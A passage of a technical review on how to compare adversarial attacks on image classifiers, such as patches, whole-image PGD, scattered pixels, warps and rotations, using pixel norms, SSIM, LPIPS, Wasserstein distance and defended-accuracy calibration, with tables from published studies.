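Depending on the norm, the patch is a twentieth of the size of the whole-image perturbation, about the same size, or 64 times as large. The two are close in L1 only because of the patch size and ε used here.

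Suppose we insist on equal L2. One way is to keep the patch's area and weaken its changes. An L2 norm of 6.1 spread over 7,500 values allows a root-mean-square change of 0.07, or 18/255. That is a faint pattern on a small part of the image, and hardly a patch attack in the usual sense. The other way is to keep the strong changes and shrink the patch. If a patch covers a share a of the image with a root-mean-square change of c, its L2 norm is c√(ad), which matches a whole-image attack at ε when

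$$a = (\varepsilon / c)^2.$$

For ε = 4/255 and c = 0.4, this gives 0.15% of the image, a square less than 9 pixels wide.

Attacks can fall anywhere between these extremes, because FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack can all run inside a mask, as they do in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025). PGD at 4/255 on the whole image, 8/255 on a quarter of it and 16/255 on a sixteenth all have the same largest possible L2 norm. Running these three settings on the same network would show how concentrating the perturbation affects an attack when the search method stays the same.

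Comparing attacks at equal L∞ is much less informative. Every perturbation confined to a mask is also available to a whole-image attacker with the same L∞ limit, so a patch can do more damage only if the whole-image search is poor. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, limited both patches and PGD to 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. Their CIFAR-10 patches were 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, covering 1.6% to 25% of the image. The patches reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 94.0% to 79.0%, while PGD reduced it to 2.1%. These results show that faint patches are weak, but they are little evidence about the patches that Brown and colleagues had in mind.

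Area works well as a budget for comparing patches with each other, and plotting robust accuracy against area gives a good robustness curve. But area can't be used to compare patches with whole-image attacks, which cover 100% of the image at every ε.

### Visible patches and PGD in one experiment

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared patches with whole-image attacks in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*. The next table gives their results on VGG-19, an undefended ImageNet network. PGD had a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. The last row is their own attack, which makes faint changes in the regions that contribute most to the network's decision.

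| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.70% | 0.91 | 168,919 | 5,452 | 14.92 | 0.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.33% | 0.95 | 200,256 | 299 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| Brown patch | 99.48% | 0.90 | 14,700 | 8,223 | 70.57 | 1.00 |
| LaVAN patch | 95.10% | 0.96 | 7,500 | 5,985 | 73.53 | 1.00 |
| Qian and colleagues | 99.80% | 0.99 | 98,431 | 168 | 1.33 | 0.08 |

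The success rates are all so high that they barely distinguish the attacks, but the perturbation sizes differ a great deal. The Brown patch's L2 norm is nearly five times PGD's, although PGD changed more than eleven times as many values.

The two attacks have nearly the same SSIM, 0.90 and 0.91, but this doesn't show that they are equally visible, because for a visible patch the SSIM of the whole image mostly measures the patch's area. Windows inside the patch score close to 0 and windows far from it score exactly 1, so a patch covering 10% of the image gives an average of about 0.90 whatever it looks like. PGD gets a similar score because it mildly degrades the whole image.

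The table also has some errors. A 224 by 224 image has only 150,528 values, fewer than the paper reports PGD changing. The paper gives the patches' areas as 10% and 3%, which implies different image sizes, since 14,700 values are 10% of 147,000 and 7,500 values are 3% of 250,000. Two other attacks have impossible norms. One changed 15 values by at most 1 each, which allows an L2 norm of at most 3.9, yet the paper reports 8.69. I would not rely on the exact ratios, but from the arithmetic above I would expect a patch to have several times the L2 norm of PGD.

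The attacks' success rates differ more on other networks. Perturbations computed on VGG-19 fooled ResNet-50 on 57.6% of images with PGD and 24.5% with the Brown patch. On one adversarially trained VGG-16 network, PGD succeeded slightly more often than the patch (66.0% of images versus 63.9%), but on another the patch succeeded more often (75.8% versus 63.5%).

### Patches designed to be hard to see

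Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, let the attacker alter a large region, 84 by 84 pixels or 14% of the image, and tried to hide the changes from people. Their attack searches for a region where the network is sensitive to changes but people are not, which favours textured areas over smooth ones. It then adjusts the pixels, aiming to preserve their base colour, with a penalty for changes that people would notice.

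They compared this attack with ordinary patches and with PGD confined to a mask at 16/255, all targeting the label "toaster". These results are for one ImageNet network, Swin Transformer Base.

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM inside patch | SSIM of whole image | LPIPS inside patch | LPIPS of whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown patch | 97.9% | 0.003 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| LaVAN patch | 100% | 0.004 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
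| PGD in a mask | 70.5% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Dutta and Zhang | 99.4% | 0.97 | 0.994 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The first two rows confirm the point about SSIM and area. A ruined region covering 14% of the image should leave an SSIM of about 0.86, and windows that straddle the region's border lower the score a little further. Masked PGD's success rate is unusually low on this network. On the other three it was between 96.5% and 98.8%.

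Dutta and Zhang also showed pairs of clean and attacked images to 28 people, all with a background in machine learning. The participants picked out the attacked image 94.5% of the time for masked PGD and 4.2% of the time for the new attack. Masked PGD was easy to spot even though its whole-image SSIM was 0.94 or 0.95 on all four networks, higher than the 0.91 that Qian and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD. Whole-image SSIM can be high despite obvious damage in one place because it is an average over the whole image.

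Measuring only inside the patch avoids this problem but ignores area. When Dutta and Zhang enlarged their patch from 2% to 14% of the image, its success rate rose from 72.2% to 99.4%. The SSIM inside the patch also rose, from 0.64 to 0.97, because the attack could spread its changes more thinly. Whole-image SSIM stayed between 0.991 and 0.994. The larger patch was probably less visible, so area alone is a poor guide to visibility when the attacker is trying to hide the patch. Reporting SSIM both inside the patch and over the whole image at least shows whether a given score came from concentrated or spread-out changes.

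The study did not include an attack on the whole image. The natural one to add would be PGD at 6/255, because its maximum L2 norm is about 9, the same as for the masked version at 16/255.

### Scattered and contiguous pixels

Comparing attacks that change the same number of pixels (equal L0) is a cleaner way to test whether grouping those pixels helps. A 16-pixel square is one of many ways to choose 16 pixels, so an attacker who can choose any 16 pixels will, with a perfect search, do at least as well as one limited to a square.

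*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) compares attacks that change 4, 9 or 16 pixels, arranged as squares, rows, columns, diagonals or scattered points. The attacks were tested on two ordinary ImageNet classifiers and four multimodal models, which match images with written descriptions, using 100 images per model. They used only the models' output probabilities and searched by differential evolution, which maintains a population of candidate perturbations, combines them into new ones, and keeps the best. With 300 candidates and 100 rounds, each attack made up to 30,000 queries per image.

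Changing scattered pixels usually worked better than changing a square patch with the same number of pixels. Against the model CLIP, 16 scattered pixels produced the target label on 68% of images, compared with 50% for a 4 by 4 square. Both classifiers and another multimodal model, GroupViT, were also most vulnerable to scattered pixels. On AltCLIP, the square succeeded slightly more often at 16 pixels but less often at 4 and 9.

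ALIGN was the exception. A 4 by 4 pixel square covering less than 0.02% of the image caused some error on 99% of images. Squares did better than scattered pixels for targeted attacks too. Botocan and colleagues suggest this is because ALIGN processes images with small convolutional filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, which a compact square can disrupt completely. CLIP and the other two multimodal models first cut the image into tiles, so scattered pixels can disturb more tiles at once.

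That may be right, but a square can't be inherently stronger than the best scattered choice, so the search for scattered pixels must have missed a better choice on ALIGN. That search was also harder. It had to set 80 numbers, for the position and colour of each of 16 pixels, while the search for a square had to set 50 with the same number of queries. The filters may explain why good squares are so easy to find. Even random squares fooled ALIGN 85% of the time.

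Scattered-pixel attacks look much stronger with a better search method. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) repeatedly moved and recoloured a few pixels at random and kept each change that helped. With 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet image, and at most 10,000 queries, the attack raised the error rate to 98.2% on VGG-16 and 95.8% on ResNet-50. A version of PGD designed for L0 reached only 87.0% and 81.2%, even though it had access to the gradients.

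The unit of the limit also matters. When the limit was 50 channel values instead of 50 whole pixels, the error rates fell to 92.8% and 88.8%, and Croce and colleagues warn that the two limits are not directly comparable. Their patches were 20 by 20 squares, or 400 pixels, so comparing the patch attack with the 50-pixel attack would mix the effect of shape with that of an eightfold difference in L0.

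Changing fifty pixels to extreme values also gives an L2 norm close to that of a whole-image attack. If the pixels' 150 values are originally spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is set to 0 or 1 at random, the L2 norm is about 7, compared with at most 6.1 for PGD at 4/255. Scattered pixels are therefore a better intermediate case between patch and whole-image attacks than a patch covering 5% or 10% of the image.

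### Does a patch need to be hard to see?

Brown and colleagues argued that attackers may have no reason to hide their attacks. Many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a person who notices a strange sticker may take it for art. On this view, an L2 norm of 35 is no reason to call a patch weak, since the attacker never had to keep the norm small.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made the argument more general. They distinguished attackers by what they are allowed to submit:

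- a change that people cannot distinguish from the original
- any change that preserves the content
- any input that does not look suspicious
- any input with the required kind of content, such as some picture of a cat
- anything at all.

One of their examples is a person who streams a boxing match illegally and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will put up with odd cropping or a border to see the match, so the changes can be obvious as long as the match is still watchable.

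Matching a patch to PGD by norm is hard to justify because the two attacks usually suit attackers with different access. Someone who can put a sticker on a table usually can't alter every pixel the camera records, so they can't run PGD on the whole image at any ε. An attacker who controls the image file can, and has little reason to limit the changes to a masked region unless the mask helps the search or the result survives printing better. If only the content has to remain recognisable, that attacker can also use an ε far above 4/255. For security, the comparison that matters is which available attack succeeds most often, given what the attacker can access, what they know and what has to remain recognisable.

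I think this argument is convincing for security, but Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations, such as learning how networks differ from human vision. A common distance still makes sense for those purposes. Visibility can also matter when no person is looking. Dutta and Zhang tested their attacks against SAC, a defence that finds and removes patches. The Brown patch's success rate fell to 2.7% and masked PGD's to 11.6%, while their own attack still succeeded every time. They computed the patches without taking the defence into account, so a visible patch designed to evade SAC might do better.

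Even an attacker who doesn't care about being noticed has to leave the true label intact. If a patch covers the whole banana, a classifier that doesn't report a banana hasn't been fooled. Asking viewers to name the main object, as Sharif and colleagues did in their study of pixel norms, would therefore be a more suitable test than asking whether two images differ, since nearly everyone would notice a 50 by 50 patch. An evaluator could enlarge the patch, and separately raise PGD's ε, until viewers named the object correctly equally often under both attacks, then compare the attacks' success rates at those settings. The budget would also have to include the patch's position, because a patch in the corner can be much larger than one over the object before people stop recognising the object.

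## Comparing spatial transformations with pixel changes

Unlike a patch attacker, who can paint any colour inside a confined region, a spatial attacker can alter the whole image but has to take every new pixel value from the original picture, usually from nearby. The spatial attacker chooses how far each part of the picture moves, measured in pixels or degrees, while the ε of a pixel attack is in units of brightness.

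### Warping with a displacement for each pixel

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced a warping attack called stAdv. For each pixel i of the new image, it chooses a displacement (Δu_i, Δv_i), which points to a location in the original image. The pixel takes the value found there. The location usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation averages the four nearest ones, giving more weight to closer pixels:

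$$x'_i = \sum_{q} x_q\,(1-|u-u_q|)(1-|v-v_q|),$$

where (u, v) is the location and q runs over its four neighbours. If a displacement points 0.3 pixels to the right, from a pixel with value 100 towards one with value 200, the new value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. A slightly different displacement gives a slightly different value, so backpropagation can compute how the loss depends on each displacement.

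The attack minimises the sum of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss and τ times a smoothness penalty:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2},$$

where N(p) contains the neighbours of pixel p. The penalty adds up how much neighbouring displacements differ, and Xiao and colleagues set its weight τ to 0.05 in their main experiments. It takes the place of a pixel norm, but it measures how uneven a warp is, regardless of how far the picture moves. If every pixel moves five pixels to the left, the penalty is zero. It also sets no upper limit, so stAdv has no ε, and the amount of warping varies from image to image.

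The average root-mean-square displacement was 0.052 on MNIST, 0.0028 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 on a set of ImageNet-like photographs. The paper gives no unit. If these values are fractions of the image width, they equal about 1.5, 0.09 and 0.06 pixels.

The attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of images against five undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In a study with 93 online viewers, people saw a photograph beside its warped version for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the warped version 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But a visibly warped photograph can still look realistic, so this result is only weak evidence of whether people would notice the change.

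Xiao and colleagues also compared stAdv with pixel attacks on defended networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, FGSM succeeded on 22.8% of images, the Carlini-Wagner attack on 21.4% and stAdv on 49.2%. The two pixel attacks had an L∞ budget of 8/255, while stAdv had only its smoothness penalty. The team said it could not limit stAdv with a pixel norm. The comparison shows that training against pixel changes gives incomplete protection against warps, but it doesn't compare the attacks at equal strength.

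### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied a much simpler attack that varies only the rotation angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet), and filled the gaps with black pixels.

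They searched for the worst combination of rotation and shift in three ways. The first took 200 gradient steps from a random starting point. The second tried ten random combinations and kept the worst. The third tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under these attacks.

| Search | Queries per image, at most | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
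|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient steps | 400 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift lowered accuracy more than a gradient search that used 400 queries. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, as well as large flat areas on MNIST. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stays there. For pixel attacks, Mądry and colleagues found that searches from different random starts all reached nearly the same loss. A pixel attack can usually keep raising the loss because it has thousands of values to adjust, while a spatial attack has only the angle and two shifts and may get stuck.

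A grid over three numbers is practical because it needs only hundreds of combinations. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most errors. In the same paper, a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

Training against L∞ pixel attacks did not make models resistant to spatial transformations. Under the grid attack, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to only 6.0% and lowered accuracy on MNIST from 26.0% to 1.2%.

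Attacks that only shift the image are weaker, but they still work on recent networks. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tried all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction. The accuracy of XCiT-Small, an ImageNet transformer, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. A version built to ignore whole-pixel shifts kept its accuracy of 81.3%, but dropped to 78.2% when the attack also included half-pixel shifts.

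How a test handles the image border also matters. Those tests used wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) instead moved a cropping window across a larger photograph, which is closer to turning a camera. The worst one-pixel shift changed the predicted label on 6.5% of images for DINOv2, a large pretrained model, on 13.6% for ResNet-50, and on 2.7% for a network whose output never changes under wrap-around shifts.

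### The pixel norm of a moved edge

If a colour image 224 pixels high is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black. The column contains 224 × 3 = 672 values, and each changes by 1, so the L∞ norm of the change is 1 and the L2 norm is √672 ≈ 25.9. If the edge moves by half a pixel, interpolation gives the column a value of 0.5, which halves both norms.

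| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge moves half a pixel | 672 | 336 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Edge moves one pixel | 672 | 672 | 25.9 | 1 |
| Edge moves two pixels | 1,344 | 1,344 | 36.7 | 1 |
| Whole-image attack at 4/255, at most | 150,528 | 2,361 | 6.1 | 0.016 |

Under the customary ImageNet budgets, this edge could move by at most 0.12 pixels for L2 and 0.016 pixels for L∞. A viewer would hardly notice a movement several times as large, so both norms greatly overstate the change. The moved edge measures smaller than a whole-image attack under L0 and L1 because a single edge involves few pixels, but its L1 norm of 672 is still 17 times the customary budget of 40.

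When pixels move less than one pixel along a row, each value changes by the distance moved times the contrast with its neighbour. Warping a perfectly flat region therefore adds nothing to any pixel norm, however far the pixels move, while the same displacement at a sharp edge adds a great deal.

Once an edge has moved more than one pixel, the L∞ norm of the change stops growing, and the L2 norm grows only with the square root of the distance. Real images behave similarly. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) reports average L2 norms of 5.2, 8.1 and 10.3 after shifting MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image width, so quadrupling the shift roughly doubled the norm.

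Sometimes a large norm reflects real damage to the image, because interpolation can destroy fine detail even when an attack only moves pixels. If the one-pixel stripes from the earlier example move sideways by half a pixel, every new value is the average of a black and a white pixel, so the stripes become uniform grey.

### Pixel changes and warps on the same networks

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) compares pixel attacks, spatial attacks and combinations of them on the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-32s, five of them adversarially trained. The pixel attack was PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The warping attack was stAdv with an added hard limit of 1.6 pixels on each displacement. Rotations were limited to 7.5° and shifts to 3.2 pixels. In a combined attack, PGD adjusted the pixel changes and the movements together.

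The table shows accuracy in percent. "Pixel" means PGD, and each row gives the attack used in training.

| Trained against | No attack | FGSM | Pixel | Rotation + shift | Warp | Pixel + rotation + shift | Pixel + warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.40 | 18.02 | 0.00 | 56.02 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 90.07 | 95.01 | 0.49 | 62.11 | 2.56 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Pixel | 81.28 | 47.83 | 38.14 | 58.91 | 14.02 | 18.70 | 5.42 |
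| Pixel + rotation + shift | 83.53 | 47.45 | 34.29 | 70.27 | 16.05 | 28.24 | 4.97 |
| Warp | 83.62 | 18.33 | 0.36 | 71.41 | 23.90 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Pixel + warp | 82.07 | 47.06 | 36.71 | 63.98 | 24.30 | 24.82 | 9.74 |

Whether pixel changes or warps do more damage depends on which attack the network was trained against. The network trained against pixel changes kept 38.14% accuracy under pixel changes and 14.02% under warps. The network trained against warps kept 0.36% under pixel changes and 23.90% under warps. Engstrom and colleagues had also found that combining the two kinds of attack lowers accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate drops.

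The rotation and shift column probably makes that attack look weaker than it is, because Jordan and colleagues searched for the angle and shift with gradients, the method that did badly in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

The results also raise doubts about the strength of the pixel attacks in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. Under PGD at 8/255, the network trained against pixel changes misclassified 53% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Xiao and colleagues' pixel attacks, with the same budget, succeeded less than half as often against a similar network.

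Jordan and colleagues compared the size of the changes by measuring LPIPS and SSIM for several pairs of limits. They used the network trained against both pixel changes and warps.

| Warp limit (pixels) | Pixel limit (0–255 scale) | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | none allowed | 5.00 | 3.63 | 24.30% |
| none allowed | 8 | 2.83 | 1.79 | 36.09% |
| 1.6 | 8 | 4.13 | 2.75 | 9.74% |
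| 1.6 | 2 | 3.45 | 2.57 | 22.03% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 28.20% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2.63 | 1.56 | 22.81% |

(The accuracy under pixel changes alone is 36.09% here and 36.71% in the previous table. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to matter.)

Warping alone lowered accuracy 12 points more than pixel changes alone, but its LPIPS distance was 77% larger, so these two rows do not show which attack is stronger at equal distance. A smaller warp that matched the pixel attack's LPIPS distance might lower accuracy less than the pixel attack, or still lower it more. In Laidlaw and colleagues' viewer study, which compared attacks at matched visibility, the warp never outperformed the L∞ attack.

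The last row does support a ranking. Adding up to 0.4 pixels of warp to the pixel attack lowered accuracy from 36.09% to 22.81% and left the images closer to the originals by LPIPS and SSIM. A combined attack at half of each limit, with a pixel budget of 4 and up to 0.8 pixels of warp, also beat the pixel attack on all three measures. Adding a pixel budget of 2 to the full warp improved on warping alone.

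An attack with more freedom makes smaller changes, probably because the margin loss stops rewarding further change once the network returns a wrong label. With both spatial transformations and pixel changes available, the attack can reach that point sooner and use less of the perturbation it is allowed.

Jordan and colleagues also removed the limits and searched for the smallest LPIPS distance at which each attack succeeded, using the network trained against pixel changes. Both attacks succeeded on every image, which makes their distances easier to compare. Allowing spatial changes as well as pixel changes reduced the average LPIPS distance by 32% and 1 − SSIM by 36%. However, an attack that optimises LPIPS can also exploit its errors. Ghildyal and Liu showed that warps can do this. They used stAdv to reverse LPIPS's results, and the same images also caused errors in other similarity measures.

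Newer results leave it unclear which kind of attack is stronger. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network trained against L∞, warping and recolouring attacks kept 55.3% accuracy under L∞ and 71.3% under stAdv on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Warping did less damage here, whereas Jordan and colleagues found that it did more damage to a network trained against both kinds. The limits on the two kinds of attack have no common scale, so either result could come from the choice of limits alone.

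Testing each attack over a range of limits would give a better answer. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) tests an addition to existing pixel attacks this way, running each original attack at many values of ε and plotting success against visibility. Lowering ε makes any attack less visible, so the addition counts as an improvement only if it beats points already on that curve. An evaluator could vary the displacement limit for warps in the same way, then compare both attacks' success rates at equal LPIPS.

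### Images that only a combination can reach

Jordan and colleagues proved that combining the two kinds of change makes new images available. Let the pixel limit be ε and the warp limit be s, where s is at most one pixel horizontally and vertically. The theorem requires two pixels in the image:

- a pixel p in a smooth area, where all eight neighbours differ from p by less than ε/(2s)
- a pixel q at an edge, where a neighbour directly beside, above or below differs from q by more than ε/s.

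Suppose a warp moves p's source by h horizontally and v vertically. The three neighbouring pixels in the interpolation then have a total weight of h + v − hv, which is at most 2s. The value of p therefore changes by less than 2s × ε/(2s) = ε. A pixel attack can change p by the full ε, which is more than a warp alone can. At q, moving the source a distance s towards the contrasting neighbour changes the value by more than s × ε/s = ε, which exceeds the pixel attack's limit. Neither attack alone can produce an image with both changes.

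With ε = 8 grey levels and s = 0.4 pixels, p's neighbours must be within 10 grey levels of p, and q must have an adjacent pixel that differs from it by more than 20 grey levels. Most photographs contain both kinds of pixel. Jordan and colleagues checked 384 CIFAR-10 images and found at least one of each kind in every image.

The evidence that combinations are stronger comes from the accuracy tables. The theorem does not show that any of the new images fools a network, and it does not cover the 1.6-pixel limit from the main experiments because the proof only applies to movements to adjacent pixels.

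### A limit on displacement

The simplest budget for a warp is the largest distance any pixel may move. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) maximises the loss over bounded displacements, as PGD does over bounded pixel changes. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces stAdv's smoothness penalty with an Lp limit on the displacements. Either version turns stAdv into a fixed-budget attack, so plotting robust accuracy against the limit gives a robustness curve.

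The same budget works for universal attacks. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) computes one set of displacements and applies it to every image. Comparing it with stAdv at equal displacement would show how much weaker an attack becomes when all images share one warp, and would not require a pixel norm.

But displacement is a poor scale for comparing warps with other attacks. An FGSM image usually contains values that no small warp could produce, so it has no displacement to measure. Even for a warped image, the displacement can't be recovered by comparing it with the original, because pixels in a flat region could have moved any distance within it, so the evaluator needs the attack's record of how far it moved each pixel.

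Equal displacements can also look very different. Moving neighbouring pixels one or two pixels in opposite directions is enough to scramble fine texture, while a uniform shift of the same size is hard to see. Jordan and colleagues kept the smoothness penalty, which discourages such scrambling, alongside their limit. Resolution also matters, because 1.6 pixels is 5% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.7% of that of a 224-pixel photograph.

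A limit on how far each pixel can move is poorly suited to rotations. Rotating a 224 by 224 image by 5° moves its corners by about 14 pixels and leaves the centre in place. A limit that allows this rotation would also let a warp move every pixel independently by up to 14 pixels. Rotations therefore usually have their own limit in degrees.

### Wasserstein distance

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed a measure that takes movement into account and needs only the two images. It treats brightness as a material and asks how much work it takes to rearrange one image into the other. After scaling both images so that their values add up to 1, the distance is

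$$d_W(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \;\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j.$$

Π_ij is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the weight applied to each unit moved, such as the distance between i and j in pixels.

If a row of six pixels has values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, shifting the bright part one pixel to the right gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. All the brightness moves by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The L∞ norm is also 1, its largest possible value. If all six pixels instead become grey, with a value of 0.5, the L∞ norm is 0.5, but half of the brightness has to move three pixels, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.5. The shift is therefore the larger change under the L∞ norm but the smaller one under the Wasserstein distance.

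Wasserstein distance also grows more evenly than L2 as the shift gets larger. For the MNIST shifts of 5%, 10% and 20%, Hu and colleagues measured average Wasserstein distances of 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2.

Wong and colleagues used a Wasserstein budget of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel. Their attack lowered an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%, even though this budget is too small to allow a one-pixel shift of the whole image, which has a distance of 1.

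A more basic problem is that the scaling step ignores overall brightness. Hu and colleagues divided every value in the MNIST test images by 30, which left the Wasserstein distance at zero. A network trained to resist Wasserstein attacks then misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. To fix this, they required both images to have the same total brightness. That rules out dimming, but also the moved edge described earlier, since turning a white column black darkens the image. Most warps and pixel attacks change the total at least slightly, so this stricter version cannot measure them as they stand.

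A perturbation can also be much smaller than its budget allows. Projecting exactly onto the Wasserstein budget is too slow to repeat at every step, so Wong and colleagues used an approximation. Hu and colleagues found that the resulting perturbations were often less than half the size allowed. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also reports that the approximate projection kept distances far below the limit and made the attack much weaker. With larger steps and a different gradient rule, Hu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network to 20%, compared with 82% under the original attack. Both attacks had a budget of about 0.1, counting 1,024 pixels per image.

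Stronger attacks can also exceed the budget. When Hu and colleagues kept the original projection and clipped the pixel values afterwards, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average. They solved this by including the valid pixel range in the projection. Another shortcut limits how far brightness can move. With a 5 by 5 window, for example, the attack cannot represent shifts of more than 2 pixels.

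An evaluator should therefore compute the exact distance for each finished image. This requires solving for about a million values of Π_ij for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, and about 2.5 billion for one channel of a 224 by 224 photograph.

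## Matching attacks by their effect on a defended model

Displacements, patch areas and pixel norms have no common unit, so some researchers compare perturbation budgets by defended accuracy instead of by distance between images. They treat two budgets as equal when the best available defence against each gives the same accuracy. For example, if the best network trained against warps keeps 67% accuracy at some warp limit, and the best network trained against L∞ attacks keeps 67% at ε = 8/255, the two budgets are considered equal.

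### Adversarial training accuracy

Kang, Sun and colleagues define adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), as the best accuracy that adversarially trained models reach under attack A at size ε. The definition is in *advex-uar*, the code and calibration tables for their 2019 paper. They measured ATA with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The paper's eight attacks are L∞, L2, L1, an attack on JPEG coefficients, an elastic warp similar to stAdv, and three that overlay optimised patterns of fog, snow or Gabor noise (a stripy texture).

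Each attack has six sizes. The smallest barely hurts a model trained to resist the attack, with an ATA between 84.0% and 85.9% for all eight attacks. The team capped the largest size where people could still recognise the images, or where the trained models' accuracy fell below a threshold (40% on CIFAR-10, and lower on ImageNet-100 because it has more classes). OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the work, notes that an attack makes full use of a large budget only against a strong defence. Images made against an undefended network would therefore make a large budget look harmless.

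The L∞ attack is the reference, and its sizes double from 1 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. For every other attack, the team chose six sizes whose ATA values roughly match those of L∞. The table lists each size followed by its ATA in percent for five of the attacks.

| Attack | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1: 84.6 | 2: 82.1 | 4: 76.2 | 8: 66.9 | 16: 40.1 | 32: 12.9 |
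| L2 | 150: 85.0 | 300: 83.5 | 600: 79.6 | 1,200: 72.6 | 2,400: 59.1 | 4,800: 19.9 |
| JPEG | 0.0625: 85.0 | 0.125: 83.2 | 0.25: 79.3 | 0.5: 72.8 | 1: 34.8 | 2: 1.1 |
| Elastic | 0.25: 85.9 | 0.5: 83.2 | 2: 78.1 | 4: 75.6 | 8: 57.0 | 16: 22.5 |
| Fog | 128: 85.8 | 256: 83.8 | 512: 79.0 | 2,048: 68.4 | 4,096: 67.9 | 8,192: 64.7 |

At each of the first four sizes, the ATAs for all eight attacks are within ten points of one another, but the match is poor after that. Quadrupling the fog size from 2,048 to 8,192 lowers ATA by less than four points, so the ATA for fog never gets near the 12.9% for L∞ at size 32.

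These values give another way to convert an L∞ budget into an L2 budget. Interpolating in the L2 row shows that the L2 size with the same ATA as an L∞ size of 2, 4, 8 or 16 is always between 190 and 225 times as large. For the usual L∞ budget of 4/255, matching by effect gives an L2 budget of about 3.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 2.95 from equal volume and 4.7 from equal visibility.

### Scoring a model against the best defence

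The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a model M under attack A compares its accuracy with ATA over all six sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Suppose a model's accuracy at the six elastic sizes is 80%, 70%, 40%, 20%, 5% and 0% (invented figures). These add up to 215, and the elastic ATA values add up to 402.3, so the model's UAR is 53. The same accuracies under fog, where the ATA values add up to 449.6, would give a UAR of 48. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained against the attack.

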